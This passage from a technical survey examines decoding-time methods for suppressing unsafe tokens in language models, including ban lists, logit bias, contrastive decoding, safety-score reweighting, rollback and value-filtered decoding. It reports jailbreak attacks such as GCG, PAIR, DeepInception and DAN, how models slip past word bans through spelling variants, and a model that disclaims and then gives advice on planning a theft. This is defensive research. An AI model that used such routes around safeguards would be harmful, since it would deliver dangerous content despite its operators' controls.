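ASAp scored badly because it kept reaching its limit of 2,000 model runs, often after a word or two. The ban caused misspellings instead. Unable to use the letter "i", the model wrote "unches" for "inches", and in other answers it dropped the vowel or replaced it with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. A safety filter that did this would misspell the text without stopping the reader from making out the word.

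These averages are rough because each method has only 25 ratings. If the spreads that Melcer and colleagues report are standard deviations, the gap between the ban and AprAD (0.96) is a little over twice its standard error, and the gap between AprAD and no constraint (0.16) could easily be due to chance. The test also restricts the model much more than any word list would, since most English sentences contain every common vowel.

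A second experiment, closer to ordinary use, tried to stop the code-writing model Starcoder2-15B from calling functions that do not exist. On the 233 tasks where the methods gave different output, the unconstrained model solved 21.4% at the first attempt, compared with 22.1% under the ban, 25.9% with AprAD and 26.1% with ASAp. AprAD needed only 8% more model runs than the unconstrained model. The ban blocked an invented function name only when it was about to appear, which hardly helped, presumably because the code leading up to it was already wrong.

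### Why word lists miss and misfire

A tokeniser may split a listed word into several tokens, so the program has to choose which of them to ban. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which might be split into "cat" and "atonic". If the program bans the first token, the model loses every word that begins with that token. *RealToxicityPrompts* used a more careful filter, which bans only the token that would complete a listed word. "Cat" stays available, and the program bans "atonic" only straight after it. But by that point the model has already written "cat" in a sentence about a patient in a stupor, and it must finish the word another way, perhaps as "cat-like".

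Most tokenisers also treat "kill", "Kill", "KILL" and "kill" with a space in front as different tokens, and "killing" may be another, so banning one leaves the others available. Even if the list includes every variant, the model can usually assemble the word from smaller tokens, such as "k" and "ill". Paech and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models got around bans with small spelling changes or closely related word forms. This requires no intention, because the ban removes the most likely spelling and the next most likely is often a variant of it.

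Matching the finished text instead of the tokens catches a banned word however it is split into tokens, but it can also catch harmless words that contain a banned one. Melcer and colleagues mention this happening with profanity, which is known as the Scunthorpe problem after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. Paech and colleagues avoid most such cases by requiring that no letter come directly before or after the match, so a ban on "cat" doesn't affect "cation".

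Synonyms are harder to deal with. Suppose that after "He threatened to" the model gives 50% to "kill", 30% to "sue", 10% to "murder" and 10% to "leave". Banning "kill" doubles the probability of "murder" to 20%. Banning "murder" as well helps with this sentence, but each word added to the list also blocks harmless uses, such as killing a process, weeds or time, or "a murder of crows".

A list also does not stop harmful text that contains no listed word. Instructions for a dangerous chemical reaction, for example, use the same vocabulary as an ordinary chemistry lesson.

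### What the word filter achieved on GPT-2

The test in *RealToxicityPrompts* also covered toxic openings and compared the word filter with other methods. These are the shares of openings for which at least one continuation was toxic:

| Method | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unaltered | 88% | 48% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% |
| Learned adjustment for every token | 80% | 39% |
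| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |

The third row is for a method that uses learned numbers instead of a list. The researchers trained a small add-on to estimate how strongly each token in the vocabulary is associated with toxic or non-toxic text, then shifted all the logits accordingly at every step. This did slightly better than the ban, and the model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 18.0 to 19.0. There is no matching figure for the word filter, so the best-known test of a word list is little help in judging how much the list harms fluency.

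Both methods give a token the same adjustment in every context, and neither worked nearly as well as further training. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues later used a separate toxicity classifier to filter whole continuations. With this filter, 31% of toxic openings and 5% of non-toxic ones still had a toxic continuation, compared with 81% and 43% for the word filter in the table. They used a different base model, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is very large.

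All these models predate safety training, so the table probably overstates how much toxicity a word filter would remove from a current model's everyday answers.

### Whose words the method suppresses

A filter can also remove the ordinary language of particular groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2, including PPLM and GeDi, and measured the altered models' perplexity on harmless tweets. None of the methods was a plain word list. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

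Unaltered GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. That ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's strength. The absolute numbers need some caution, because some of the rise comes from training the steering models on news-site comments and testing them on tweets.

People noticed the difference too. The researchers had each model add 30 tokens to the first half of 100 tweets, 50 of them in African-American English. Crowdworkers then compared each continuation with one from unaltered GPT-2. More than 80% found GeDi's text less relevant to the opening. Ratings for relevance, fluency and style were lower when the opening was in African-American English.

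Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mark it as toxic, and a lot of abuse names the minority it is aimed at. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the names of minorities as signs of toxicity. A word list has no training data, but its compiler can make the same mistake by banning a word that is an insult from one speaker and an ordinary form of address from another, since the ban applies to both uses.

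The usual toxicity score can miss such damage and may even improve because of it. In the *RealToxicityPrompts* data, Perspective's toxicity scores rose slightly with the likelihood that a text was in African-American English (a correlation of 0.16 for the openings and 0.21 for their original continuations). A filter can therefore improve its score by suppressing the dialect. The concern extends beyond GPT-2. Paech and colleagues list the suppression of legitimate dialects among the possible harms of their 2025 method, and recommend that a person review any list before it is used.

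### Bans against backtracking on long lists

*Antislop* contains the clearest evidence on how long ban lists affect a modern model's writing, although its lists contain clichés rather than unsafe words. Paech and colleagues collected phrases that language models use more than human writers do, such as "voice barely above a whisper", and tried several ways of removing them from fiction written by Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model. One method, a ban, gave the first token of each listed phrase a logit bias of −100. GPT-5 then judged 1,000 stories per method for grammar, coherence, repetition and overall quality.

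The unaltered model scored 67.8 out of 100. Banning 8,000 listed patterns lowered the score to 28 and made the stories repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. Paech and colleagues consider the ban unusable with as few as 2,000 patterns.

The Antislop Sampler instead lets the model finish a listed phrase, then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The model can therefore still use "voice" in other sentences. This method removed all the listed patterns, and the judged quality of the text was slightly higher than the unaltered model's.

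The sampler can also penalise a token instead of banning it. It multiplies the token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ runs from 0 to 1, which is the same as subtracting $23s$ from its logit. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, $s$ is 0.2 and the user wants an essay on tapestry weaving. The model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", 0.0005. The penalty cuts the probability of "tapestry" to 0.0099, but "mural" is still less than a tenth as likely. A rule that discards any token below that threshold removes "mural", so the model writes "tapestry". At $s = 0.4$, which subtracts about 9 from the logit, the sampler removed 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

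Going back so often cut the rate of output by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, making the model roughly 3 and 25 times slower. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, since few applications need such long lists. An operator who streams the answer to the user would also have to hold back the last few words, in case the program withdraws them. To avoid the slowdown, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the sampler's corrections. This removed 83 to 92% of the patterns and left the judged quality almost unchanged, but fine-tuning has the drawbacks of retraining that run-time methods are meant to avoid.

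The figure of 28 is probably too pessimistic for a safety list. Paech and colleagues chose phrases that the model uses constantly, so $m$ was high at many steps, whereas unsafe words are rare in answers to benign prompts. Banning the first token of a phrase is also the crudest version of the method. Banning only the token that completes a phrase, as in *RealToxicityPrompts*, would have left far more of the vocabulary available, but they did not test this. Their quality scores also come from judge models, and they call for human raters to repeat the test. The comparison is still a good reason not to ban the first token of a long phrase, whatever the phrase means.

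### Access to the logits

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its logits freely, but access to the logits of commercial models is less certain. OpenAI's chat interface has long offered a setting called logit_bias, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. It is unclear which of the company's current models still support it. The reference for OpenAI's newer Responses interface lists log-probabilities among the data a reply can include, which lets a developer read some of the scores but not change them. According to a comment in *provider openai*, the code of a third-party client, OpenAI's reasoning models reject sampling settings such as temperature. The comment does not mention logit_bias, and it is weak evidence because an outside programmer wrote it.

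It is safest to test the exact model before designing anything that relies on logit bias. A bias of +100 on one unlikely token should make the model repeat only that token. If the output looks normal, the service is not applying the bias, and a ban would also fail without an error.

Backtracking needs a different kind of access to the model. One version of the Antislop Sampler works through an interface, but the interface must return the most probable tokens at each step and be able to continue a half-written text.

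A developer who receives only text from the model can still use rejection sampling, which means discarding any answer that contains a listed word and asking again. If 2% of answers contain one, this takes 1.02 attempts on average. The accepted answers follow exactly the model's own distribution over answers without listed words, so they avoid the distortion caused by banning tokens at each step. The user has to wait for the complete answer, and the program needs a limit on retries, because a question about the "kill" command could otherwise make it retry for a very long time.

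## Suppressing tokens with a second model or a safety score

A word list lowers a token's logit by the same amount in every sentence. Other methods calculate the adjustment at each step from the preceding text, so they can lower the logit of "kill" after "He threatened to" but not in a question about a frozen program. Some compare the logits of a safer model with those of a less safe one. Others use a classifier or reward model to score each candidate token for safety.

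### Comparing two models

DExperts, the GPT-2-era method with two small helper models, adds the difference between the helpers' logits to those of the base model:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \alpha\,(z_i^{+} - z_i^{-})$$

Here $z_i^{+}$ comes from the expert, $z_i^{-}$ from the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each token by $(p_i^{+}/p_i^{-})^{\alpha}$ and then rescales. If the expert gives "kill" a probability of 1% and the anti-expert gives it 10%, a strength of 1 divides its weight by ten. When the expert and anti-expert assign the same probabilities, the base model's probabilities don't change.

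Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, apply the same formula to chat models but change the strength at every token. Their expert is a small model fine-tuned to refuse 36 harmful prompts and to answer 18 ordinary ones as before. The other helper is the same small model before fine-tuning. The strength at token $t$ is

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\text{base}}\,(1 - e^{-\beta d_t})\,e^{-\gamma (t-1)}$$

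where $d_t$ is the total difference between the helpers' probabilities for a set of tokens typical of refusing or agreeing. With the paper's settings ($\alpha_{\text{base}} = 10$, $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 0.05$), a difference of 0.2 at the first token gives a strength of 8.6, and a difference of 0.01 gives 0.95. The last factor cuts the strength by 91% at token 50 and by more than 99% at token 100. The method therefore mostly acts on the opening of the answer, and the base model writes the rest almost unaided.

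Steering a large model by the difference between two small helpers, as DExperts and SecDecoding do, passes on fewer gaps in knowledge than moving it directly towards one small expert. The two helpers have much the same gaps, so the subtraction cancels many of them. *SafeDecoding* (2024) moves the large model directly towards a single expert, which is fine-tuned from the large model itself. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* tested this method with a much smaller expert. When a model of 1.1 billion parameters steered one of 13 billion, strong steering severely damaged the answers to school mathematics problems, and weak steering did not make the model safe enough.

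Contrastive decoding uses only two sets of logits. In its safety version, the "expert" is the model that the user is talking to, the "amateur" is an unsafe model, and the program subtracts one from the other:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i^{\text{expert}} - \alpha\, z_i^{\text{amateur}}$$

The amateur can be the base model itself, run a second time with a prompt that encourages bad behaviour. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that do this. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ACD, which learns two prompts made of numbers rather than words. It uses 600 example answers to tune one prompt for refusing harmful requests and the other for obeying them. At each token, ACD subtracts $\alpha$ times the logits under the harmful prompt from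 the logits under the safe one.

### Why plain subtraction can ruin text

A logit is the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Plain subtraction therefore gives each token the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p_i^{\text{expert}}}{(p_i^{\text{amateur}})^{\alpha}}$$

and at $\alpha = 1$ it ranks tokens by the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose a common word has a probability of 0.6 in both models, and a stray token has 0.00001 in the expert and 0.0000001 in the amateur. The common word's weight is 1 and the stray token's is 100. The program now picks the stray token 100 times as often as the common word, although the expert alone would have written it once in 100,000 attempts.

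Plain subtraction treats a token as safe if the unsafe model gives it a low probability, but at any point in a sentence, nearly the whole vocabulary has a low probability, and most of it would be nonsense there. Truncating after the subtraction doesn't help, because top-k sampling then keeps the tokens with the highest ratios between the two models' probabilities.

Text quality drops most on harmless prompts, because the two models tend to agree on them. If the models agree exactly, each token's weight becomes $p_i^{\,1-\alpha}$, which has the same effect as raising the temperature to $1/(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1$, every token in the vocabulary is equally likely.

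A small change to the formula removes most of the problem:

$$\tilde z_i = (1+\alpha)\, z_i^{\text{expert}} - \alpha\, z_i^{\text{amateur}}$$

The weight is now $p_i^{\text{expert}}$ multiplied by $(p_i^{\text{expert}}/p_i^{\text{amateur}})^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1$ the common word has a weight of 0.6 and the stray token 0.001, so the common word wins by 600 to 1. When the models agree, the result is the expert's own distribution. Plain subtraction at strength $\alpha$ ranks tokens in the same order as the corrected form at strength $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, but with a flatter distribution:

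| Strength in plain subtraction | Equivalent temperature when the models agree | Strength in the corrected form that gives the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

A strength of 1 sounds moderate, but in plain subtraction it is as extreme as the corrected form can get.

The corrected form can still fail at high strength. At $\alpha = 3$, the stray token's weight rises to 10, which is again the highest. A floor on the expert's probability prevents this at any strength. For example, discarding every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability removes the stray token before any comparison. But a floor can also remove the safe answer. When a jailbreak prompt has made "Sure" almost certain, "Sorry" may fall below the floor, and subtraction can't restore it. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* describes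 the same problem with keeping only the tokens that both models rank highly. When the two models' predictions differ a lot, its method accepts the top tokens of either.

Tests outside safety fit this account. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) subtracted an intermediate layer's logits from the model's final logits to try to correct factual errors. In one configuration on Qwen-8B, plain subtraction preserved only 1% of the previously correct answers and dropped the correct token to rank 4,533. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) compared the effect of contrastive strengths from 0 to 1 on general output quality. Strengths up to 0.5 consistently gave better results than those from 0.6 upwards, and answer length barely changed.

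### Reweighting by a safety score

The alternative is to give each candidate token a safety score $V_i$, based on the prompt and the text so far, and to use

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{\lambda V_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\lambda V_j}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength. This is the Gibbs form, and in practice the program simply adds $\lambda V_i$ to each logit. It is the best possible trade between safety at the next token and closeness to the base model, in the sense that it maximises

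$$\sum_i q_i V_i - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

To see why, let $q^{*}$ be the Gibbs distribution and $Z$ the sum in its denominator. For any distribution $q$, the expression equals $\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^{*})\right)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the expression is largest when $q = q^{*}$.

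In the earlier example, the model continued "He threatened to" with "kill" (50%), "sue" (30%), "murder" (10%) or "leave" (10%). Suppose a classifier scores "kill" and "murder" 0 and the other two 1. With $\lambda = 2$, "sue" rises to 62% and "leave" to 21%, while "kill" falls to 14% and "murder" to 3%, even though nobody listed "murder" as a synonym to suppress.

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the method can multiply the odds between two tokens by at most $e^{\lambda}$, which is 7.4 in this example. A stray token with a probability of 0.00001 therefore stays negligible. Contrastive methods use the same formula with unbounded scores. Setting $V_i$ to $\ln(p_i^{+}/p_i^{-})$ gives DExperts, and $-\ln p_i^{\text{amateur}}$ gives plain subtraction.

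The formula gives the best tradeoff at the next token, but this can still lead to a poor answer if the score ignores what the model is likely to write afterwards. When $\lambda = 1$ and $V_i$ is the logarithm of the probability that the finished answer will be safe, the Gibbs form becomes the exact correction for step-by-step bans described earlier. Value-filtered decoding, for example, approximates this correction with a trained estimate.

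ARGS (2024) approximates the score with a reward model and considers only the most probable tokens. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) implements this method with the top ten. A guard model, a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers, scores the text with each candidate added, and the program adds $\beta$ times the guard's logit for "safe" to that candidate's logit. Unlike plain subtraction, this method can't choose a token outside the top ten, but the guard has to run on ten texts for every token of the answer.

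*Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SASA, which uses the base model's own embedding of the text so far instead of a second language model. The researchers use labelled examples to calculate a flat boundary between the embeddings of toxic and non-toxic text. For each candidate token, SASA measures how far the extended text would lie on the safe side of the boundary. It then converts these distances into numbers between 0 and 1 with a softmax and adds $\beta$ times each number to that token's logit. In one hostile example, this lowered the probability of continuing with "die" from 0.03 to 0.003.

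### What the CARE experiment found

Hu and colleagues directly measured how much plain subtraction reduces text quality. The expert was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, prompted to be helpful and safe. The amateur was a version of the same model with its safety training removed, prompted to be unhelpful, dishonest and willing to obey any command. They tested five subtraction strengths from 0 to 1 on prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

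A guard model classified each answer as harmful or not. To measure quality, GPT-4o compared each answer with its own answer to the same prompt, with the pair presented in both orders. The researchers turned the verdicts into a win rate, giving clear wins and losses three times the weight of narrow ones.

As the strength rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. On prompts where the original answer had been safe, the quality score fell from 64.5 to almost zero. An empty reply would have scored about as well on quality and been safer. Some of the improvement in safety may come from the guard model classifying broken text as harmless.

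Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to intervening on every query and every token. That is part of the reason, but the ratio argument given earlier suggests that the formula also contributed. That argument is derived from their formula, and they neither reported nor tested it. They used plain subtraction and, by their description, applied top-p and top-k only afterwards, so nothing removed stray tokens before the subtraction. A run with the corrected formula or a floor would show how much of the collapse came from the formula and how much from applying it everywhere. Without that run, the experiment is strong evidence against plain subtraction at full strength but much weaker evidence against contrastive methods in general.

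The quality score also has limits. BeaverTails includes many doubtful requests, such as how to make a walkway slippery, so the originally safe answers are not all answers to ordinary benign prompts. Surprisingly, a model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o more often than not. Perhaps GPT-4o refused more of these prompts, or the judge favoured fuller answers. Neither would explain a fall in the score to almost zero.

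### Rolling back flagged passages

CARE intervenes only when a guard model finds the text unsafe. The program withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user, and after every 20 new tokens the guard model checks the question and the whole answer so far. If it finds the text unsafe, the program deletes the 40 hidden tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and generates the passage again with an intervention. If five attempts fail, the program continues anyway, so harmful text can still reach the user.

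The intervention can be contrastive decoding, ARGS or a new method called introspection. In introspection, the program shows the model its own unsafe draft and prompts it to write a brief criticism that starts with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism becomes part of the answer, and the model continues from there.

| Method | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
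| Contrastive decoding at every token, α = 1 | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| ARGS at every token, β = 10 | 11.59% | 53.12 | – |
| Rollback, then ordinary sampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding, α = 1 | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Rollback, then ARGS, β = 10 | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Rollback, then introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Contrastive decoding with rollback produced fewer harmful answers than contrastive decoding at every token, and it kept most of the text's quality. The results at different strengths also fit the ratio argument. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 lowered harmful answers only from 10.06% to 9.17% and left quality nearly unchanged (58.34 and 57.70). The large drop in harmful answers came between 0.5 and 1, where quality fell by another eight points. At full strength, the method may work partly by filling 40 tokens with text so odd that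 it disrupts the harmful answer.

Applied at every token, ARGS barely improved on the unaltered model's 12.28%. The safety score may contribute little to its lower quality, because Hu and colleagues ran ARGS at a temperature of 1.0 without top-p, but ran the base model at 0.7 with a top-p of 0.8.

Introspection had the best balance of safety and quality, although its safety lead over contrastive decoding (4.53% harmful against 4.57%) is too small to matter. The instruction to reflect and the opening phrase each helped on their own (5.79% and 6.09% harmful), and opening with "...wait..." worked about as well as the apology (4.44% harmful, quality 54.72).

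Introspection also disrupts the flow of the text. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to find out where a girl he likes lives. The model interrupts its answer three times to apologise, twice in mid-sentence, and restarts its list each time. In another, a user asks how people fake being hit by cars. The model begins to describe the techniques, apologises, and gives advice on avoiding the scam instead. A reader would notice these breaks even though the deleted passages are hidden.

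The waiting figures count the tokens generated before a user sees any text, which is 40, plus 40 for each rollback. An average of 57 means a little over four rollbacks for every ten answers. The figures leave out the time the guard model takes, and the guard in these tests has 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model it checks. Hu and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation. It rolls back once, applies the intervention to the rest of the answer and stops checking. With contrastive decoding at full strength, this version gave 3.54% harmful answers and a quality of 45.41. They report an average wait of 40 tokens for it, but their own formula would add the rollback.

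Allowing more attempts soon stopped helping, and harmful answers levelled off at about 4.5%. Hiding more tokens reduced them to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens, but quality gradually declined. This last result is hard to interpret because the largest buffer listed for the test was 60 tokens with one retry, and those settings can average 120 only if the program rolled back every answer.

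The same guard model triggered the rollbacks, supplied the scores for ARGS and judged the final answers, so any harm it fails to detect is not counted in these results.

*SafeSpec* later made rollback faster by combining it with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. On Qwen3-32B it reduced attack success rates by 15% and still ran about twice as fast as normal.

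### Methods that report little loss

Wang and colleagues say that SecDecoding keeps the model's helpfulness "with minimal degradation". That is fair for the two Qwen2 models they tested, but less so for the Llama3 models, from which other developers had removed the safety training:

| Target model | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Depth (1 to 5) | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 4.38 → 4.27 | 3.86 → 3.79 | 64.0 → 64.3 | 57.5 → 56.8 |
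| Qwen2-72B | 4.65 → 4.58 | 4.07 → 4.03 | 80.2 → 79.9 | 77.2 → 74.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.37 → 4.07 | 3.92 → 3.50 | 64.3 → 63.6 | 51.9 → 43.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 4.69 → 4.30 | 4.45 → 3.77 | 81.1 → 79.6 | 66.2 → 54.4 |

The first two scores are a judge model's ratings of full answers. MMLU tests general knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Both are multiple-choice here, and the model answers with a single token. On Llama3-70B, SecDecoding lowered the TruthfulQA score by almost 12 points and made the written answers noticeably shallower, but it lowered the MMLU score by only 1.5 points.

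The paper also claims that changing the strength does not compromise helpfulness, but the researchers tested this by varying $\alpha_{\text{base}}$ from 1 to 15 and measuring quality only with MMLU. In the table above, MMLU scores barely changed even where the other scores fell, so the sweep gives very little evidence about the quality of prose at high strength.

Across seven kinds of jailbreak, SecDecoding reduced the average attack success rate from 68% to 1% on Qwen2-7B and from 90% to 12% on Llama3-70B. The test counted an attack as a failure if the first 32 tokens of the answer contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This especially favours SecDecoding, which measures the disagreement between its helpers on much the same phrases and uses an expert trained to produce them. The test would also count an attack as a failure if the model apologised and then complied. On DAN, another well-known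 family of jailbreaks, between 28% and 44% of attacks still succeeded.

Wang and colleagues also report good results on GPT-3.5, using only the five most probable tokens at each step. Most of the figures in their GPT-3.5 table, including those for the undefended model, match the Qwen2-7B results exactly, which suggests a copying error. Wang and colleagues also say the method can backfire when the helpers and the large model come from different families. If the models prefer different wordings for a refusal, the correction can lower the probability of both wordings and let an unsafe token through.

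When SecDecoding was combined with speculative decoding, Llama3-70B generated 7.2 tokens per second, the same as with no defence, and Qwen2-72B ran 1.5 times as fast as with no defence. Without speculative decoding, SecDecoding slowed Llama3-70B to 2.3 tokens per second.

The main evidence that SASA preserves quality is perplexity. On difficult openings from RealToxicityPrompts, Ko and colleagues report a toxicity of 0.426 for SASA and 0.481 for RAD, a method that steers with a separate reward model. Both had a perplexity of about 7.2. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, SASA had a toxicity of 0.142 and a perplexity of 6.3, compared with 0.264 and 10.5 for RAD. These results suggest that SASA harms the text less than a strong competitor does. They don't show how much quality was lost relative to the unaltered model, and repetitive text can also have low perplexity.

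Zhang and colleagues tested ACD's safety on seven models and five sets of harmful prompts, and the average share of harmless answers rose from 71% to 92%. They tested quality on only three of the models, with 100 prompts from AlpacaEval and 100 from TruthfulQA. The AlpacaEval win rate against an older OpenAI model stayed at 83% for one model, rose from 88% to 89% for another and fell from 92% to 85% for the third. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval for such a difference is roughly ten points either way if the two samples are treated as independent. The seven-point fall could therefore be chance, and a real loss of the same size could easily have gone unnoticed in the other two models.

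The ACD sweep of strengths measured only safety, which rose and then fell as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. The paper attributes the fall to a large $\alpha$ suppressing too many good candidates, and recommends 0.4 or 0.5. In plain subtraction, 0.5 corresponds to a strength of 1 in the corrected form, so ACD avoids the range where CARE's quality collapsed. The two papers don't conflict, since neither the small loss nor the collapse is much evidence of what happens at the other's strength.

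The benefit also depends on the model. Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct already have thorough safety training, and their share of harmless answers was 98 to 100% before Zhang and colleagues applied ACD and 100% afterwards. They report no quality scores for these two models, but even a small loss of quality on such prompts would be hard to justify for so little safety gain.

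## Deciding when to suppress

Most answers from a modern chat model need no intervention. If 1% of a service's answers are unsafe, intervening on every answer alters 99 safe answers for each unsafe one, while a method that leaves 95% of the safe answers alone alters about five.

Developers can limit when they intervene in three main ways. They can suppress tokens only at the start of the response, where a jailbreak usually takes effect. They can check each candidate token and suppress only those that make a safe ending too unlikely. Or they can intervene only after a detector flags the text.

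### The first two tokens

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" by far the most likely first word, words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", remain among the top candidates. Their method makes those words more likely for the first two tokens, then returns to normal decoding. They expected that intervening at every token would make answers overcautious and slow.

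To train the method's expert, the researchers gave the model 36 harmful requests, kept the replies that GPT-4 recognised as refusals, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on these in under a minute. At each of the first two tokens, the program goes down both models' rankings until they share at least five tokens, and discards the rest. It then scores each shared token as

$$P_i = p_i + \alpha\,(p_i^{+} - p_i)$$

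where $p_i$ is the base model's probability, $p_i^{+}$ is the expert's, and $\alpha$ is 3.

Suppose a jailbreak gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 in the base model and 0.10 in the expert, while "Sorry" has 0.05 and 0.80. The scores are −1.5 for "Sure" and 2.3 for "Sorry", so the answer opens with a refusal. On a benign prompt, "Sure" might have 0.90 and 0.80, and "Sorry" 0.02 and 0.10. The scores are 0.60 and 0.26, so greedy decoding still picks "Sure". But sampling in proportion to these two scores would produce a refusal 30% of the time, compared with about 2% for the base model. The main tests used greedy decoding, so their quality figures may not hold for a service that samples.

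| Measure | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, GCG (gibberish suffix) | 100% → 4% | 32% → 0% |
| Attack success, PAIR (request reworded by a model) | 88% → 4% | 18% → 4% |
| Attack success, DeepInception (ready-made template) | 100% → 0% | 10% → 0% |
| MT-Bench, judged quality out of 10 | 6.70 → 6.63 | 6.38 → 6.07 |
| Just-Eval, judged helpfulness out of 5 | 4.25 → 4.07 | 4.15 → 3.93 |
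| Extra time per token | 7% | 3% |

The losses of quality are small, largely because the intervention is short. When the Vicuna expert wrote whole answers by itself, it scored 3.46 on MT-Bench because it refused many harmless requests, and it was no safer than the combination.

### Answers that turn harmful later

Nothing protects the answer after the second token. Xu and colleagues call it rare for a response to refuse a harmful request and then go along with it, but this happened in 31 of 250 responses (12%).

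Their attack success rate can miss such answers because, like SecDecoding's, it is based on checking for refusal phrases. On Guanaco, another open-weight model, SafeDecoding cut DeepInception's success rate from 100% to 2%. GPT-4 still gave those responses an average harm score of 2.54 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5, down from 4.34. If 98% of them had been real refusals, the average would have been close to 1. On Dolphin, a model without safety training, DeepInception succeeded every time with or without SafeDecoding.

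A harmful answer can begin safely even without a jailbreak. In an example from Einbinder and colleagues, someone asks Mistral-7B for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The unaltered model writes about twenty words saying that it does not endorse illegal activities, then gives advice on planning a theft. There is nothing in that opening for a method that acts on two tokens to correct, and the method has stopped by the time the advice starts.

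### A threshold on the value

Value-filtered decoding, the method that Einbinder and colleagues propose, checks every token of the answer. It uses the value introduced earlier, the probability that the base model would finish the answer safely. Let $V_i$ be the value after adding candidate token $i$. The filter removes every token whose value is below a threshold $c$ and rescales the others:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{Z_c} \ \text{ if } V_i \ge c, \qquad q_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z_c = \sum_{j:\,V_j \ge c} p_j$$

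This method bans a new list of tokens at every step. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of $-\ln Z_c$ nats from the base model, the smallest of any distribution that avoids those tokens.

The filter differs from the Gibbs form mainly on harmless text. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% and values of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70. With $c = 0.5$, all three pass, so the filter changes nothing. The Gibbs form with $\lambda = 2$ changes the probabilities to 77%, 16% and 7%, although no candidate was dangerous. If the third candidate's value were 0.2, the filter would remove it and raise the other two to 78% and 22%.

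Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so the program draws one token from the base model and scores only that. If the token passes, the program keeps it. Otherwise it draws 39 more and uses the first that passes, which gives exactly the filtered distribution. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest value, so unsafe text can still get through.

If the values are exact, filtering can't lower the average safety of the answers to any prompt. The current value is the average of the candidates' values, weighted by their probabilities, so removing the lowest ones raises it. But the guaranteed minimum is only $c$, so with $c = 0.3$ the filter permits a token after which the base model would have a 70% chance of finishing with an unsafe answer.

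### Limiting unnecessary interventions

The threshold also limits how many safe answers the filter can disturb. Suppose the base model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time ($p = 0.9$), so that 90 of 100 answers end safely and 10 do not. By the definition of value, half of the answers that fall to a value of 0.5 will still end safely. At most 10 of those answers can be unsafe, so at most 10 can be safe, which is 11.1% of the 90 safe answers. At a value of 0.3, three answers end safely for every seven that do not, so at most 4.3 safe answers can fall that far, or 4.8% of the 90.

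In general,

$$\Pr(\text{value ever falls below } c \mid \text{safe answer}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\;\middle|\;\text{safe answer}\right]$$

where the mean is over the prompts of the safe answers. Einbinder and colleagues prove this by following the odds that an answer will end badly, divided by the same odds at the start:

$$S_t = \frac{1-V_t}{V_t}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

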